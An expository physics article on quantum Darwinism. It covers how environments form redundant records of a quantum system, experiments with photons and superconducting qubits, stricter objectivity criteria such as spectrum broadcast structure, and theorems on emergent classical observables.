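Suppose a system qubit starts in |+⟩ and interacts with 1,000 environment qubits. Each environment qubit ends in one of two states with overlap 0.9, depending on whether the system is 0 or 1. The best measurement on one environment qubit identifies the system's value 72 per cent of the time.

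Overlaps multiply, so the two possible states of an m-qubit fragment have overlap 0.9^m. The fragment is in an even mixture of them, and the eigenvalues of its density matrix are (1 ± 0.9^m)/2. As long as the fragment is small, the remaining qubits decohere the system almost perfectly, so H(S) and H(SF) are both one bit and cancel. That leaves

I(m) = h((1 + 0.9^m)/2), with h(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p).

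Tran, Tran and Ho (2026) derive the same expression for a circuit of this kind in *Quantum Darwinism through apparatus-mediated environmental recording*. For large fragments, the values follow from the symmetry of the plot.

| Qubits in the fragment | Mutual information (bits) |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.29 |
| 5 | 0.73 |
| 9 | 0.889 |
| 10 | 0.910 |
| 20 | 0.99 |
| 500 | 1.00 |
| 990 | 1.09 |
| 999 | 1.71 |
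| 1,000 | 2.00 |

With a tolerance of 0.1, a fragment needs ten qubits to pass the threshold of 0.9 bits, so the redundancy is 1,000/10 = 100. With a tolerance of 0.01, it needs 21 qubits, and the redundancy falls to about 47.

The count is slightly too high, because mutual information is an upper limit on what a measurement can extract. The best measurement on ten of these qubits identifies the system's value 97 per cent of the time, which gives 0.80 bits. Extracting 0.9 bits takes 15 qubits, and there are 66 fragments of that size.

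Redundancy also takes much more interaction than decoherence does. A thousand qubits with overlaps of 0.99 decohere the system almost completely, but a fragment needs 100 of them to reach 0.9 bits, so the environment holds only ten copies.

The plot shows that information is present but not how to extract it. Torvinen, Keski-Vakkuri and Pranzini (2026), in *Quantum Darwinism and the quality of Petz recovery*, studied one method, the Petz map, a standard construction for approximately undoing a noisy process. They applied it to fragments of different sizes and compared the reconstructed state with the system's original one. The quality of the reconstruction also levelled off as the fragment grew. But they found good recovery in cases without objectivity too, so good recovery alone does not establish objectivity.

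### Light from a grain of dust

Photons make a good environment for storing records because they hardly interact with one another. Riedel and Zurek (2010), in *Quantum Darwinism in an Everyday Environment*, calculated how many records photons carry. They considered a glass-like sphere in a superposition of two nearby positions, lit from one direction by thermal radiation such as sunlight. They assumed that the sphere and the distance between the positions were both much smaller than the wavelength of the radiation, and that the sphere was too heavy to recoil.

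Suppose the light has been shining for a time t, much longer than the decoherence time τ. A fraction f of the scattered photons, if it is less than half, then carries

I ≈ ln 2 − ½ exp(−ft/τ)

in natural units. The missing information shrinks exponentially as the fraction grows. Setting it equal to δ ln 2 and solving for 1/f gives the redundancy:

R = (t/τ) / ln[1/(2δ ln 2)].

At a tolerance of 0.1 the logarithm is about 2, so the light gains about one new copy every two decoherence times. The decoherence rate grows as the sixth power of the sphere's radius, so copies accumulate a million times more slowly for a sphere a tenth as wide.

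Even so, Riedel and Zurek estimate that one microsecond of sunlight imprints the location of a dust grain a micrometre across about 100 million times in the scattered photons. At a tolerance of 0.1, that implies a decoherence time of about five femtoseconds. The estimate is rough, because the formula assumes a sphere much smaller than the wavelength of the light, which is about half a micrometre for visible light. But if the estimate were a thousand times too high, there would still be 100,000 copies.

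Decoherence does not always produce copies. Riedel and Zurek repeated the calculation for a sphere lit equally from every direction. The superposition decohered as the formula predicts when averaged over directions, but the photons carried no copies of the position. Scattering records the position by changing the photons' directions, which were already completely random. Perfectly uniform light is unrealistic, and for sunlight or a light bulb they expect the randomness to reduce the number of copies by only a modest factor.

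Strasberg (2026), in *Redundant Records of the Past*, points out that human eyes cannot use these records under Riedel and Zurek's assumptions, because the information is in the photons' phases and the differences are far too small for an eye to detect. People see larger objects through the brightness, colour and direction of the light. Strasberg concludes that redundancy is necessary for objectivity but not sufficient. The hundred million copies are therefore limited evidence about human agreement, although an instrument sensitive to phase could in principle read them.

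### Experiments

Zhu, Salice and colleagues (2025), in *Observation of Quantum Darwinism and the Origin of Classicality with Superconducting Circuits*, regard three earlier tests of quantum Darwinism as preliminary because the experiments used special starting states or very few environment parts. In 2018 Ciampini and colleagues looked for redundancy in photonic cluster states, groups of photons entangled in a fixed pattern. In 2019 Chen and colleagues built a photonic simulator, which used six photons according to Lasek and Horodecki (2026) in *Environment Alignment and Redundant Record Formation in Imperfect-CNOT Quantum Darwinism*. The same year Unden and colleagues used a nitrogen-vacancy centre, a defect in diamond where a nitrogen atom sits beside a missing carbon atom. The defect's electron spin was the system and nearby nuclear spins were the environment.

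In the larger part of their own study, two superconducting qubits formed the system, prepared in (|00⟩ + |11⟩)/√2, and ten others formed the environment, standing in for photons. A gate between the system and each environment qubit rotated the latter by one random angle if the system was in |00⟩ and by another if it was in |11⟩, so each record was imperfect in its own way. The environment qubits did not interact with one another. The researchers measured all ten and reconstructed the system's state for each pattern of outcomes. With two environment qubits, these states were widely scattered. With six, and still more with ten, they clustered around |00⟩ and |11⟩.

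They then checked whether someone with only part of the environment could read the value. For fragments of two to eight qubits, they compared the number of 0s with the number of 1s. More 0s meant that the system was in 00, and more 1s meant 11. The majority became more decisive as the fragment grew. They calculated the plateau for this ten-qubit environment numerically rather than measuring it, because measuring mutual information requires reconstructing the joint state of the system and fragment, which quickly becomes impractical for larger fragments.

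They measured the mutual information itself in a smaller circuit, with one system qubit, four environment qubits and four auxiliary qubits that could mix the environment's contents. When the copying gates were perfect and the mixing gates had no effect, one environment qubit carried about one bit, and two or three carried almost no more, which gives a plateau with only three points. All four together carried about 1.83 bits, compared with 2 for an ideal GHZ state.

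One control angle set both the copying and the mixing in this circuit, so moving it away from the ideal setting made the copies worse and scrambled them at the same time. The plateau survived small departures, but the data don't separate the effects of the two faults. Zhu and colleagues also found a simpler test, a single average over measurements on the system and one environment qubit, which is zero on the plateau and generally nonzero away from it. *From compatibility of measurements to exploring Quantum Darwinism on NISQ* (2026) studies circuits in which quantum Darwinism breaks down, and uses the resulting non-classical statistics to benchmark trapped-ion and superconducting computers from IonQ and IBM.

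In a circuit like Zhu's, the experimenters choose the pointer states, start the environment qubits in a clean, uncorrelated state, and keep them from interacting with one another. Quantum theory predicts the plateau under these conditions, and the experiments confirm that real, noisy devices produce it. They do not show how often these conditions occur in nature. Strasberg writes that very few systems outside the laboratory have this kind of interaction, and that engineering one was part of what earned Serge Haroche his Nobel Prize. The diamond experiment is closer to nature, since the nuclear spins are part of the crystal. Zhu and colleagues also suggest that their results help to settle the measurement problem, but they sorted their data by the outcomes of measurements on the environment, so their analysis assumes definite outcomes.

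### When no record forms

The result for uniform light has a simple counterpart with qubits. Suppose each environment qubit starts in |+⟩ and rotates one way if the system is 0 and the other way if it is 1, so its final direction records the system's value. If a coin toss instead decides whether the qubit starts in |+⟩ or |−⟩, the system decoheres just as well. But the two starting states remain opposite after any rotation, so their average is the same whatever the system's value, and the qubit carries no record. Physicists call such environments hazy, and a partly hazy one holds partial records.

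An environment qubit can also start in a perfectly definite state and record nothing, like the qubits in Zurek's 1982 model that start in |0⟩ or |1⟩ and only acquire a phase. Lasek and Horodecki express this with an alignment parameter Λ, the squared sine of the angle between the qubit's starting direction and the axis about which the interaction turns it. If the angle of the turn is φ, the squared overlap of the two possible final states is

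1 − Λ sin²(φ/2).

With Λ = 0, the overlap stays at 1 however strong the interaction is. Adding a local magnetic field changes the effective axis, which can improve the record in a badly aligned qubit or degrade it in a well-aligned one. In simulations with up to 24 environment qubits, a less ideal interaction or a stronger field sometimes improved the records and sometimes degraded them.

They also found that averages can hide fragments that contain no information. Suppose that 100 of 1,000 environment qubits are perfect copies and the other 900 record nothing. A random fragment of 22 qubits then carries slightly more than 0.9 bits on average, which gives R ≈ 45, but about one such fragment in ten contains no information at all. Fragments need 43 qubits each for 99 per cent of them to contain the value. Many observers will agree only if most fragments contain the value, so the average overstates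 their agreement.

Redundant records can all be readable and still contain the same error. Tran and colleagues put a measuring device between the system and the environment, so that the environment qubits copy the device and never interact with the system. Without noise, this changes neither the readable information nor the redundancy. But a random flip of the device puts the same error in every record made after it. If the device has a one-in-ten chance of flipping before it makes any records, even the whole environment yields at most 0.53 bits about the system. The observers would agree with one another, but in one run out of ten they would all be wrong. Independent errors in the environment qubits do less harm because a larger fragment averages them out.

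### Interactions within the environment

Good records do not last if the parts of the environment interact with one another. Riedel and colleagues simulated a system qubit coupled to 16 environment spins, which were also coupled to each other. They drew the coupling strengths at random, with typical values of 0.1 between the system and the environment and 0.001 within the environment. With time measured in matching units, the records went through five stages.

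| Time | What fragments reveal about the system |
|---|---|
| 0.5 | Almost nothing |
| 2 | The system has largely decohered, but information grows in proportion to fragment size, so there are no spare copies |
| 10 | A few spins carry nearly the whole bit |
| 150 | The plateau is collapsing |
| 500 | Almost nothing, unless the fragment includes nearly half the environment |

Two spins affect each other appreciably after about one over their coupling, which is 10 time units for the system and an environment spin and 1,000 for two environment spins. With all 16 acting together, both times are shorter by a factor of √16 = 4, so decoherence sets in at about 2.5 and the loss of redundancy at about 250. If the two couplings had been similar, scrambling would have prevented the records from forming.

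Each environment spin records the system's value in its direction. A neighbouring spin then rotates that direction by an amount that depends on the neighbour's state. An observer with access to the spin but not the neighbour sees a blurred direction, and as more neighbours contribute, the direction becomes completely blurred. The system stays decohered throughout, and the whole environment still carries two bits of information about it. Riedel and colleagues proved that for large environments the fragments end up like those of a random state, apart from fluctuations that become exponentially rare.

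Redundancy in nature therefore depends on the environment. Riedel and colleagues contrast a large molecule in a bath of light with a lone argon atom in dense nitrogen. The photons leave without interacting with one another, so they preserve the record of the molecule's position. Collisions among the nitrogen molecules soon spread any trace of the argon atom's position beyond recovery.

The change from copying to scrambling can be abrupt. Benoît Ferté and Xiangyu Cao found this in an exactly solvable model, a random circuit that branches like a tree and spreads one input qubit over ever more outputs. For some settings of the circuit, an arbitrarily small fraction of the outputs reveals one classical bit about the input, while for others no small fraction reveals anything. A mixed regime separates these two, with a sharp transition at each end.

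### Records that survive thermalisation

Cao and Nussinov (2026), in *Redundancy from Subsystem Thermalization*, show that an environment can keep its records even when its parts interact strongly enough to thermalise. In one case the plateau forms and scrambling then destroys it, as in the spin simulation. But if the system's different states drive the environment into different macrostates, thermalisation makes the records more robust. Each small part of the environment settles into the conditions typical of its macrostate, so the macrostate can be identified from each part.

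In the sealed room with a heater, for example, air from any corner is warm if the heater has been on. The mixing that erases the details of individual molecules also spreads the heat throughout the room. Small samples occasionally mislead, because a few molecules from a cold room can happen to be fast. The chance of this falls exponentially with sample size, and Cao and Nussinov use that rate to estimate how much information a fragment of a given size contains.

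According to Strasberg, their mechanism requires the interaction with the system to change the environment's energy by a macroscopic amount. It also requires switching that interaction and the environment's own dynamics on and off. Still, it connects redundancy to quasiclassical variables, because energy is one of the nearly conserved quantities that Gell-Mann and Hartle use to define a quasiclassical realm. Scrambling within the environment cannot erase a difference in its total energy, so the conservation law that makes energy predictable also keeps a record of it readable in every part of the environment.

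### Records of the past

Strasberg's own proposal concerns the system rather than the environment. All the measures above compare a fragment with the system's present state, but people use records to find out about the past. Light from a distant object shows where the object was when the light left it. The cosmic background radiation carries information about the universe 13.5 billion years ago, and a dinosaur bone is evidence that dinosaurs lived in the past.

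A small circuit illustrates the difference. Four environment qubits copy a system qubit, and then another operation resets the system to a fixed state. The mutual information between the system and the environment drops to zero, so by the standard definition there are no records. Yet each of the four qubits still holds the value the system had before the reset. Strasberg therefore compares the readings available now with the value of a variable at an earlier time, and calls the result past redundancy. When the earlier time is the present, a plateau in past redundancy implies the usual plateau.

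Strasberg tested the idea on a simulation of Haroche's experiment. A microwave cavity starts in a superposition of zero and two photons, and 4,000 atoms pass through it one at a time, each picking up some information about the number of photons. The cavity also leaks, with a lifetime equal to the time 800 atoms take to pass through, so it is almost certainly empty by the end. He followed several groups of eight atoms. Their correlation with the cavity's present state rose and then vanished as the photons escaped, but their information about the starting number levelled off once the last atom of the group had passed.

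Past redundancy also covers records that do not come from repeated copying of a pointer state. Estimates of the fraction of *Tyrannosaurus rex* individuals whose fossils have been recovered range from one in 80 million to one in 16,000. A photon detector absorbs the photon it registers, and a cascade inside the device turns that single event into a large current. Strasberg calls such occurrences macroevents. An event that involves a lot of matter leaves many traces even if the environment does not keep monitoring the same variable.

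Redundant records of the past have a consequence for histories. Let p(r|x) be the probability that a fragment gives the reading r if x happened, and define the overlap of the readings for two alternatives as

B = Σ √(p(r|x) p(r|x′)), summed over all readings r.

B is 1 if the readings cannot distinguish x from x′ at all and 0 if they always can. The inner product of the two normalised branch vectors, which measures their interference, is a sum of contributions from each reading. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, each contribution is at most the corresponding term of B, so the interference cannot exceed B for any fragment. If the records are independent, their overlaps multiply, so a hundred readings with an overlap of 0.9 each limit the interference to about 0.00003.

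Strasberg thus derives decoherence of histories from redundancy, without assuming a distinguished system or a pointer basis. Decoherence can occur without redundancy, however. In the last stage of Riedel and colleagues' simulation, the system's alternatives no longer interfere, but the information that distinguishes them is in correlations across half the environment, where no realistic observer could read it.

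## Stricter definitions of an objective state

Mutual information includes every kind of correlation, even those that no observer could read from a fragment, so a plateau can appear where there are no usable copies. Since about 2015, several physicists have therefore proposed stricter tests. They start from a working definition close to that of Ollivier and colleagues, which requires that many observers be able to find out the state and agree on it. Le and Olaya-Castro (2018), in *Strong Quantum Darwinism and Strong Independence is equivalent to Spectrum Broadcast Structure*, make explicit that each observer must do so independently and without perturbing the state.

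### What counts as disturbance

A measurement on the environment never changes the density matrix of the system alone, so every such measurement would count as "without perturbing" if the phrase referred only to that matrix. *Roads to objectivity* (Korbicz 2020) adopts a stronger condition, which Howard Wiseman extracted from Niels Bohr's 1935 reply to Einstein, Podolsky and Rosen. Under this condition, a measurement is non-disturbing if the joint state of system and environment, averaged over the possible results, is unchanged.

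Gu (2026), in *The Structure of Shared Classical Facts in Quantum Systems*, gives a two-qubit example. If a coin toss has set both qubits to 0 or both to 1, measuring one of them in the 0/1 basis and discarding the result leaves the pair's state unchanged. In the entangled state (|00⟩ + |11⟩)/√2, 0/1 measurements of the two qubits agree just as reliably, but measuring one and discarding the result turns the state into the coin-toss mixture. Measurements of the two qubits in the +/− basis always agree before this change, but only half the time after it. Perfect agreement about 0 and 1 is therefore not enough to satisfy the definition.

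### Correlations that nobody can read

One of Gu's counterexamples to the mutual-information test uses two maximally entangled pairs of qubits. The system consists of one qubit from each pair, and each partner qubit is a fragment. The system's entropy is two bits, and each fragment has two bits of mutual information with it, so each appears to hold a full record of the system. But each fragment carries information only about its own partner, so observers who measure different fragments learn no fact in common. Blume-Kohout and Zurek's count would find no redundancy here, since it treats a redundancy of 2 as none at all, but the example shows that H(S) bits of mutual information need not be a full record.

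To separate readable from unreadable correlation, suppose someone measures the system's pointer value, obtaining i with probability pᵢ, and that the fragment is then in the state ρᵢ. The Holevo quantity is

χ = H(Σ pᵢρᵢ) − Σ pᵢH(ρᵢ).

The Holevo quantity χ is an upper limit on the classical information about i that any measurement of the fragment can yield. The rest of the mutual information is **quantum discord**, D, so I = χ + D. In the example with two pairs, each fragment has one bit of χ and one bit of D.

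The **accessible information** is the information that the best measurement yields, and it can be smaller than χ. In the earlier example of a thousand environment qubits with overlaps of 0.9, a fragment of ten qubits has χ = 0.91 bits, equal to its mutual information, but the best measurement yields only 0.80 bits. Some physicists define discord by measuring the fragment instead of the system, and they would count the missing 0.11 bits as discord. Published figures for discord are therefore not always comparable.

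Pleasance and Garraway (2017), in *An application of quantum Darwinism to a structured environment*, study a qubit that starts in its excited state and can give up its one quantum of energy to many groups of oscillators, all initially empty. At late times the partial information plot has a flat plateau, but most of the mutual information in small fragments is discord. Because a single quantum of energy cannot leave a copy of itself in every group, the accessible information grows in proportion to the size of the fragment, and a tenth of the environment yields only about a tenth of the classical information.

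However, the plot shows information as a fraction of the qubit's entropy, which is almost zero by the time of this comparison. By Pleasance and Garraway's decay formula, the qubit has at most about a one-in-a-billion chance of still being excited, so its entropy is less than a ten-millionth of a bit. The example proves that a plateau can consist largely of discord, but the amount of discord is minute.

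Le and Olaya-Castro (2018), in *Objectivity (or lack there of)*, coupled a qubit to a single environment with ten energy levels and no obvious parts. A. Pérez's existing method treats a few levels as a fragment and deletes the others. Quantum Darwinism seemed to emerge with this method. But if a fragment consists of one level, the entropies H(F) and H(SF) are both zero, and the mutual information formula gives H(S) regardless of the physics. When Le and Olaya-Castro treated each excited level as a separate two-level unit, the plateau in mutual information disappeared. Their abstract describes most of the mutual information as quantum, although their results show roughly equal shares of discord and accessible information under both methods. The false plateau came from dividing the environment badly, so this is weaker evidence against mutual information itself.

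Ryszard Horodecki, Korbicz and Paweł Horodecki gave a third counterexample, in which a system qubit and an environment qubit are in the state √p|00⟩ + √(1−p)|11⟩ with probability p, and in √p|10⟩ + √(1−p)|01⟩ otherwise. For every p, the mutual information between the two qubits equals the system's entropy. With p = 0.9, both are 0.68 bits, but the environment has only 0.21 bits of classical information about whether the system is 0 or 1.

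The plateau still has value despite these examples. *Quantum Darwinism in non-ideal environments* (2009) shows, for the standard model of one qubit and many others, that the discord is information about the system's original superposition and vanishes once decoherence is good. Le and Olaya-Castro conjecture that the plateau is misleading when the system has a significant energy of its own that does not commute with the interaction, and when system and environment are strongly correlated. Korbicz objects more fundamentally that mutual information measures the wrong thing. Its known operational meanings are the amount of local noise needed to erase all correlations and the capacity of a channel whose users already share entanglement, and neither describes people looking at scattered light.

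### Two stricter conditions

**Strong quantum Darwinism**, which Le and Olaya-Castro introduced, requires

I(S:F) = I_acc(S:F) = χ(S:F) = H(S)

for several separate fragments F, where I_acc is the accessible information. Each fragment must contain the whole pointer value in readable form, with no discord. Zurek and Michael Zwolak had already used the condition I = χ, under the name "surplus decoherence", but as an assumption about particular situations and not as part of the definition.

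**Spectrum broadcast structure** is a condition on the state itself. The system and n observed fragments have this structure if their joint density matrix is

ρ = Σ pᵢ |i⟩⟨i| ⊗ ρᵢ⁽¹⁾ ⊗ ρᵢ⁽²⁾ ⊗ ⋯ ⊗ ρᵢ⁽ⁿ⁾, with ρᵢ⁽ᵏ⁾ρⱼ⁽ᵏ⁾ = 0 whenever i ≠ j.

With probability pᵢ the system is in pointer state |i⟩ and the kth fragment is in ρᵢ⁽ᵏ⁾. Because ρᵢ⁽ᵏ⁾ρⱼ⁽ᵏ⁾ = 0 for i ≠ j, a fragment's possible states do not overlap, and a single measurement on any fragment identifies i with certainty. There are no interference terms between different values of i, and the fragments are correlated only through i. A GHZ state acquires this structure when one environment qubit is left unobserved, because the remaining qubits are then in an even mixture of all 0s and all 1s.

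Horodecki, Korbicz and Horodecki derived this form by expressing the definition of objectivity mathematically. In this definition, each observer measures a separate fragment, all the results match, and forgetting the results leaves the joint state unchanged. They also included a direct measurement of the system, which does not require a person because decoherence can perform it. Without this measurement, the observers could all agree on something other than the system's state, for example if a faulty measuring device copied the same error into every record.

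Real records are never perfectly distinguishable, so physicists measure how close a state comes to the ideal. For models in which the interaction does not disturb the pointer states, Korbicz describes an upper bound on the distance to the nearest spectrum broadcast structure. The bound is the remaining interference plus a weighted sum of the overlaps between the fragments' possible states. *Objectivity in the quantum Brownian motion revisited* (2025) tracks these two quantities over time for a particle in a bath of oscillators, and counts the particle's state as objective when both fall to zero.

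In the thousand-qubit example, if 500 qubits go unobserved and five observers take 100 each, the unobserved qubits suppress interference by a factor of 0.9⁵⁰⁰, about 10⁻²³. The overlap for each observer is 0.9¹⁰⁰, about 0.00003, and the five together give a distance of at most 0.00013 between the real state and the ideal one. Someone given one of the two states, with equal probability, could identify it correctly at most 50.007 per cent of the time.

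### The theorem and its correction

Le and Olaya-Castro proved that a state has spectrum broadcast structure if and only if it satisfies both strong quantum Darwinism and **strong independence**, which means that the fragments are uncorrelated once the pointer value is given.

The forward direction follows by calculation. If the fragment's possible states do not overlap, the fragment determines the system's value. The system then adds no entropy to the fragment, so H(SF) = H(F) and the mutual information is H(S). A measurement that distinguishes these states extracts all of this information.

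The proof of the converse uses each equality in strong quantum Darwinism in turn. Zero discord, I = χ, means that the joint state has no interference terms between pointer values and can be written Σ pᵢ|i⟩⟨i| ⊗ ρᵢ. If the accessible information also reaches χ, a known theorem implies that the matrices ρᵢ commute, so a measurement in their shared eigenbasis |j⟩ gives a classical result j. Finally, χ = H(S) means that j determines i, so the ρᵢ do not overlap. Strong independence then makes each ρᵢ a product over fragments.

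The published formula for strong independence was wrong because it required the conditional mutual information to vanish only for pairs of fragments. *Comment on "Strong Quantum Darwinism and Strong Independence"* (Feller, Roussel and colleagues, 2021) gives a counterexample with three fragments that can each be in state 0, 1 or 2. If the system is 0, all three fragments are 0. If it is 1, they are 111, 122, 212 or 221 with equal probability. An observer can determine the system's value by checking whether any one fragment is 0. Given that the system is 1, any two fragments are independent, since each is equally likely to be 1 or 2 whatever the other is. But the number of 1s is always odd, so two fragments together determine the third, and the fragments' conditional state is not a product even though it passes the pairwise test.

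The correct condition considers all the fragments at once:

I(E₁,…,Eₙ|S) = Σ H(Eₖ|S) − H(E₁…Eₙ|S) = 0.

In the counterexample, when the system has value 1, the three fragments have one bit of entropy each but only two bits together, so the left side is one bit, not zero. Le and Olaya-Castro (2021) conceded the error in their *Reply to Comment on "Strong Quantum Darwinism and Strong Independence"*. They pointed out that their proof had relied on the verbal definition, which was correct, and that strong quantum Darwinism does not involve independence.

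The corrected theorem also requires zero discord between the system and all the observed fragments together. This matters when the observers hold every qubit of a GHZ state. Gu points out that each fragment, taken alone with the system, then satisfies strong quantum Darwinism perfectly, but reading any one qubit destroys the relative phase of the whole state. The problem is slight for everyday objects because some of the light always escapes the observers.

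### Objective facts with correlated fragments

Objectivity does not require the fragments to be independent of one another. Horodecki, Korbicz and Horodecki included independence in their definition because the states they had found in models had it, and Korbicz later derived a more general structure without it. Le and Olaya-Castro give a simple example. If the system is in state 1, the fragments are either all 1 or all 2, with equal probability. If it is in state 2, they are either all 3 or all 4. Every observer can tell whether the system is in state 1 or 2 by checking whether a fragment is below 3, without disturbing anything. The fragments are still correlated for a given system state, since an observer who finds a 4 knows that every other fragment is also 4.

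In this example the fragments agree on one of four values, although the system's state takes only two. Le and Olaya-Castro's second example replaces the even mixture of all 1s and all 2s with a superposition of them, and does the same for 3 and 4. Each fragment still reveals which of its two states the system is in. But distinguishing 1 from 2 in a fragment would now destroy the superposition, so observers can no longer learn which of the four values the fragments share without disturbing the state.

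Gu proves more generally that, for a given state and division into observers, there is a unique finest set of alternatives that all the observers can read without disturbing the state. Every other exactly shared fact lumps some of these alternatives together. In Le and Olaya-Castro's examples, the finest set for the fragments has four members in the mixture and two in the superposition. The theorem does not require choosing a system or a pointer observable first.

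Gu's condition also allows each alternative to be a many-dimensional subspace, which the stricter conditions do not. Suppose independent coin tosses set two system qubits, and an environment responds only to the number of 1s. The system's entropy H(S) is 2 bits, but the number of 1s has an entropy of 1.5 bits, so no fragment can carry H(S) bits of information about the system. Strong quantum Darwinism fails even though every observer could agree on the number of 1s. A macrostate of ordinary matter is a subspace with an enormous number of dimensions, so Gu's condition suits macrostates better.

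The conditions for a complete pointer value, from weakest to strictest, are as follows.

| Condition | A state that meets it but fails the next one |
|---|---|
| Each fragment's mutual information with the system is H(S) | Two entangled pairs, with one fragment from each |
| Strong quantum Darwinism, tested one fragment at a time | A GHZ state with every qubit observed |
| Every observer can read the value and leave the whole state unchanged | Fragments that are all 1 or all 2, or all 3 or all 4 |
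| Spectrum broadcast structure | |

Gu's exact classes are fragile. Mixing the two-qubit coin-toss state with a fraction η of completely random noise makes the observers disagree with probability η/2. No exact shared fact remains, however small η is, although nobody would notice the disagreement if η were one in a million. Gu therefore supplements the theorem with bounds that relate a state's distance from an exact record to how often observers disagree and how much their measurements disturb the state.

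### Measuring how objective a state is

*The meaning of redundancy and consensus in quantum objectivity* (2022) distinguishes redundancy from consensus, two quantities previously covered by a single number. Redundancy is the largest number of fragments the environment can be divided into so that each has a full record. Consensus concerns how likely observers are to find those records. In the earlier example of 100 perfect copies among 1,000 qubits, redundancy in this sense is 100, although averaging over random fragments gave only 45. Finding a spectrum broadcast structure for one well-chosen division therefore does not show that most observers would agree. For the same reason, *The importance of using the averaged mutual information when quantifying quantum objectivity* (2024) recommends averaging over all fragments of a given size, as partial information plots usually do.

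Tank (2026), in *Functional Information in Quantum Darwinism*, counts only readable information. A fragment qualifies if its Holevo quantity is at least (1 − δ)H(S). If m is the smallest size at which at least half of all random fragments qualify, an environment of size N has redundancy R = N/m and functional information log₂ R. In a simulation with about 130,000 environment spins, the functional information levelled off at about 17 bits whatever the tolerance δ, because there cannot be more records than spins. Tank also derives the minimum heat released in making the records permanent, which doubles with each extra bit of functional information. At room temperature, making a hundred million lasting copies of one bit requires releasing less than a trillionth of a joule.

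The measure can overestimate the number of usable records, although Tank says it cannot. In the environment with 100 perfect copies, slightly more than half of all random seven-qubit fragments contain a copy, so m = 7 and R = 143. Requiring 99 per cent of fragments to contain a copy would remove the excess.

A partial information decomposition goes further by testing whether different fragments carry the *same* information. It divides the information several sources carry about a variable into a redundant part that each source has, parts unique to one source, and a synergistic part available only by combining sources. In *Quantum Partial Information Decompositions, an Operational Order on Ensembles*, Nico-Katz (2026) extends quantum versions of this decomposition from two sources to any number and applies them to the Holevo quantity.

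The result depends on the definition of the redundant part. Nico-Katz's simplest definition takes the smallest Holevo quantity among the sources. For the two entangled pairs, this gives one redundant bit, even though the fragments record different qubits. Nico-Katz acknowledges that this definition overestimates redundancy, and offers another that tests whether physical operations can convert one fragment's set of possible states into another's. The second definition is more accurate but requires a difficult numerical optimisation. The number of parts also grows from 18 for three fragments to 7,579 for five. For objectivity it is often enough to calculate the lowest part, which is the information that every fragment has by itself.

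## Whether redundancy picks out one set of observables

Gu's theorem gives a unique finest set of shared facts only for a given choice of which observer holds which part of the world. A different choice might give facts about an incompatible observable. Redundancy can define macrostates only if such rival sets of facts are impossible or there is a reason to prefer one of them. Some theorems address this for a single system by limiting the information about it that can spread. Others concern the state of many particles at one moment and establish which redundantly recorded observables can coexist.

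### One measurement for most of the environment

Brandão, Piani and Horodecki (2013), in *Generic emergence of classical features in quantum Darwinism*, considered a d-dimensional system that starts out uncorrelated with n fragments of an environment and then evolves jointly with them in any way quantum mechanics permits. They proved that, for almost every fragment, the effect is nearly the same as measuring the system and then preparing the fragment in a state that depends only on the result. The measurement is the same for all of these fragments, although the prepared states can differ.

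In symbols, let Λⱼ be the process that turns the system's initial state ρ into the final state of fragment j. There are measurement operators Mₖ, one for each outcome k, and fragment states σⱼₖ such that

Λⱼ(ρ) ≈ Σₖ Tr(Mₖρ) σⱼₖ.

For any fraction δ, at least (1 − δ)n of the fragments satisfy this with an error no larger than

[27 ln 2 · d⁶ log₂ d / (nδ³)]^(1/3).

The error ranges from 0 to 2 and measures how easily one can tell the real process from the imitation. If a fair coin toss selects one of the two and someone may use it once, they can identify it with probability at most ½ + ε/4, where ε is the error. For a qubit and 10¹⁵ fragments, all but 1 per cent of the fragments have an error below 0.011, so for those fragments they would be right at most 50.3 per cent of the time.

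The bound depends strongly on the number of fragments but not on their size. With 1,000 fragments and a tenth of them exempt, the formula gives 10.6, which is too large to constrain anything. The theorem therefore places no constraint on the ten-qubit environments of current experiments. The bound must also depend on d, because a system of n qubits could send one qubit intact to each of n fragments, and every fragment would then hold quantum information.

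Brandão and colleagues call their result the objectivity of observables. They distinguish it from the objectivity of outcomes, which requires that many observers can learn the outcome and agree on it. The theorem does not guarantee this. For random states, which have no plateau, the formula holds trivially, because each small fragment ends up in almost the same state whatever the outcome k. But if each of t observers can identify the outcome with an error probability of at most δ, Brandão and colleagues show that all of them can agree with probability at least 1 − 6tδ^(1/4). This bound is very cautious, since ten observers would need individual error rates below 10⁻¹⁵ for it to guarantee a 99 per cent chance of agreement. Adding up the individual errors gives the stronger bound 1 − tδ, provided each observer has one measurement that works for every initial state.

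### How much "the same measurement" rules out

The common measurement can be a generalised measurement, or POVM, whose operators have to be positive and add up to the identity but need not be mutually exclusive projectors. This leaves more room for disagreement than one might expect from the theorem.

Take a qubit and a measurement with four outcomes, each a pair of signs (a, b), with operators

M = ¼[1 + (aX + bZ)/√2],

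where X is the +/− observable and Z is the 0/1 observable. The sign a identifies |+⟩ or |−⟩ correctly 85 per cent of the time, and b identifies |0⟩ or |1⟩ equally well. Now suppose the environment copies a into half of its fragments and b into the other half. Brandão and colleagues' formula holds exactly, with a single measurement for every fragment. Yet half the observers have good evidence about one observable and the other half have equally good evidence about an incompatible one, and each kind of evidence can have as many copies as one likes.

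Such rivals can coexist only if both are noisy. If the copies in one group identified 0 and 1 with certainty, every M would have to be proportional to |0⟩⟨0| or |1⟩⟨1|, and no other fragment covered by the theorem could contain any information about + and −. Perfect records therefore fix the observable, which the general theorem does not do. Quantum macrostates, in the sense used so far, are subspaces, so only perfect or nearly perfect records give macrostates.

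### Quantum Markov blankets

With 10¹⁵ fragments, the exempt 1 per cent still amounts to 10¹³. This looks too generous, because a system cannot be strongly entangled with many others at once. Qi and Ranard (2020), in *Emergent classicality in general multipartite states and channels*, removed the excess. They showed that all the exceptions lie in a region Q whose size does not depend on the size of the environment. For every group R of fragments outside Q, one fixed measurement accounts for everything the group can reveal, with error at most ε, and Q contains at most

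2d⁶ ln d · |R| / ε²

fragments, where |R| is the number of fragments in the group. For a qubit, single fragments and an error of 0.1, that is about 8,900 fragments, whether the environment has a million or 10²³.

Qi and Ranard call Q a quantum Markov blanket. In classical statistics, a variable's Markov blanket is a set of other variables whose values, once known, make that variable independent of everything else. Here, measuring Q makes the system nearly independent of any small group outside Q.

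The proof constructs the blanket by first picking the fragment, and the measurement on it, that reveal most about the system. It then repeatedly adds the fragment and measurement that reveal most beyond the earlier results, for m steps in total. Measurement results are classical, so together they cannot share more information with the system than its entropy S. The m gains therefore add up to at most S, and at least one is no larger than S/m. The choice at that step was the best available, so no other fragment could have added more than S/m. The fragments collected before that step are the blanket, and their measurement results determine the common measurement.

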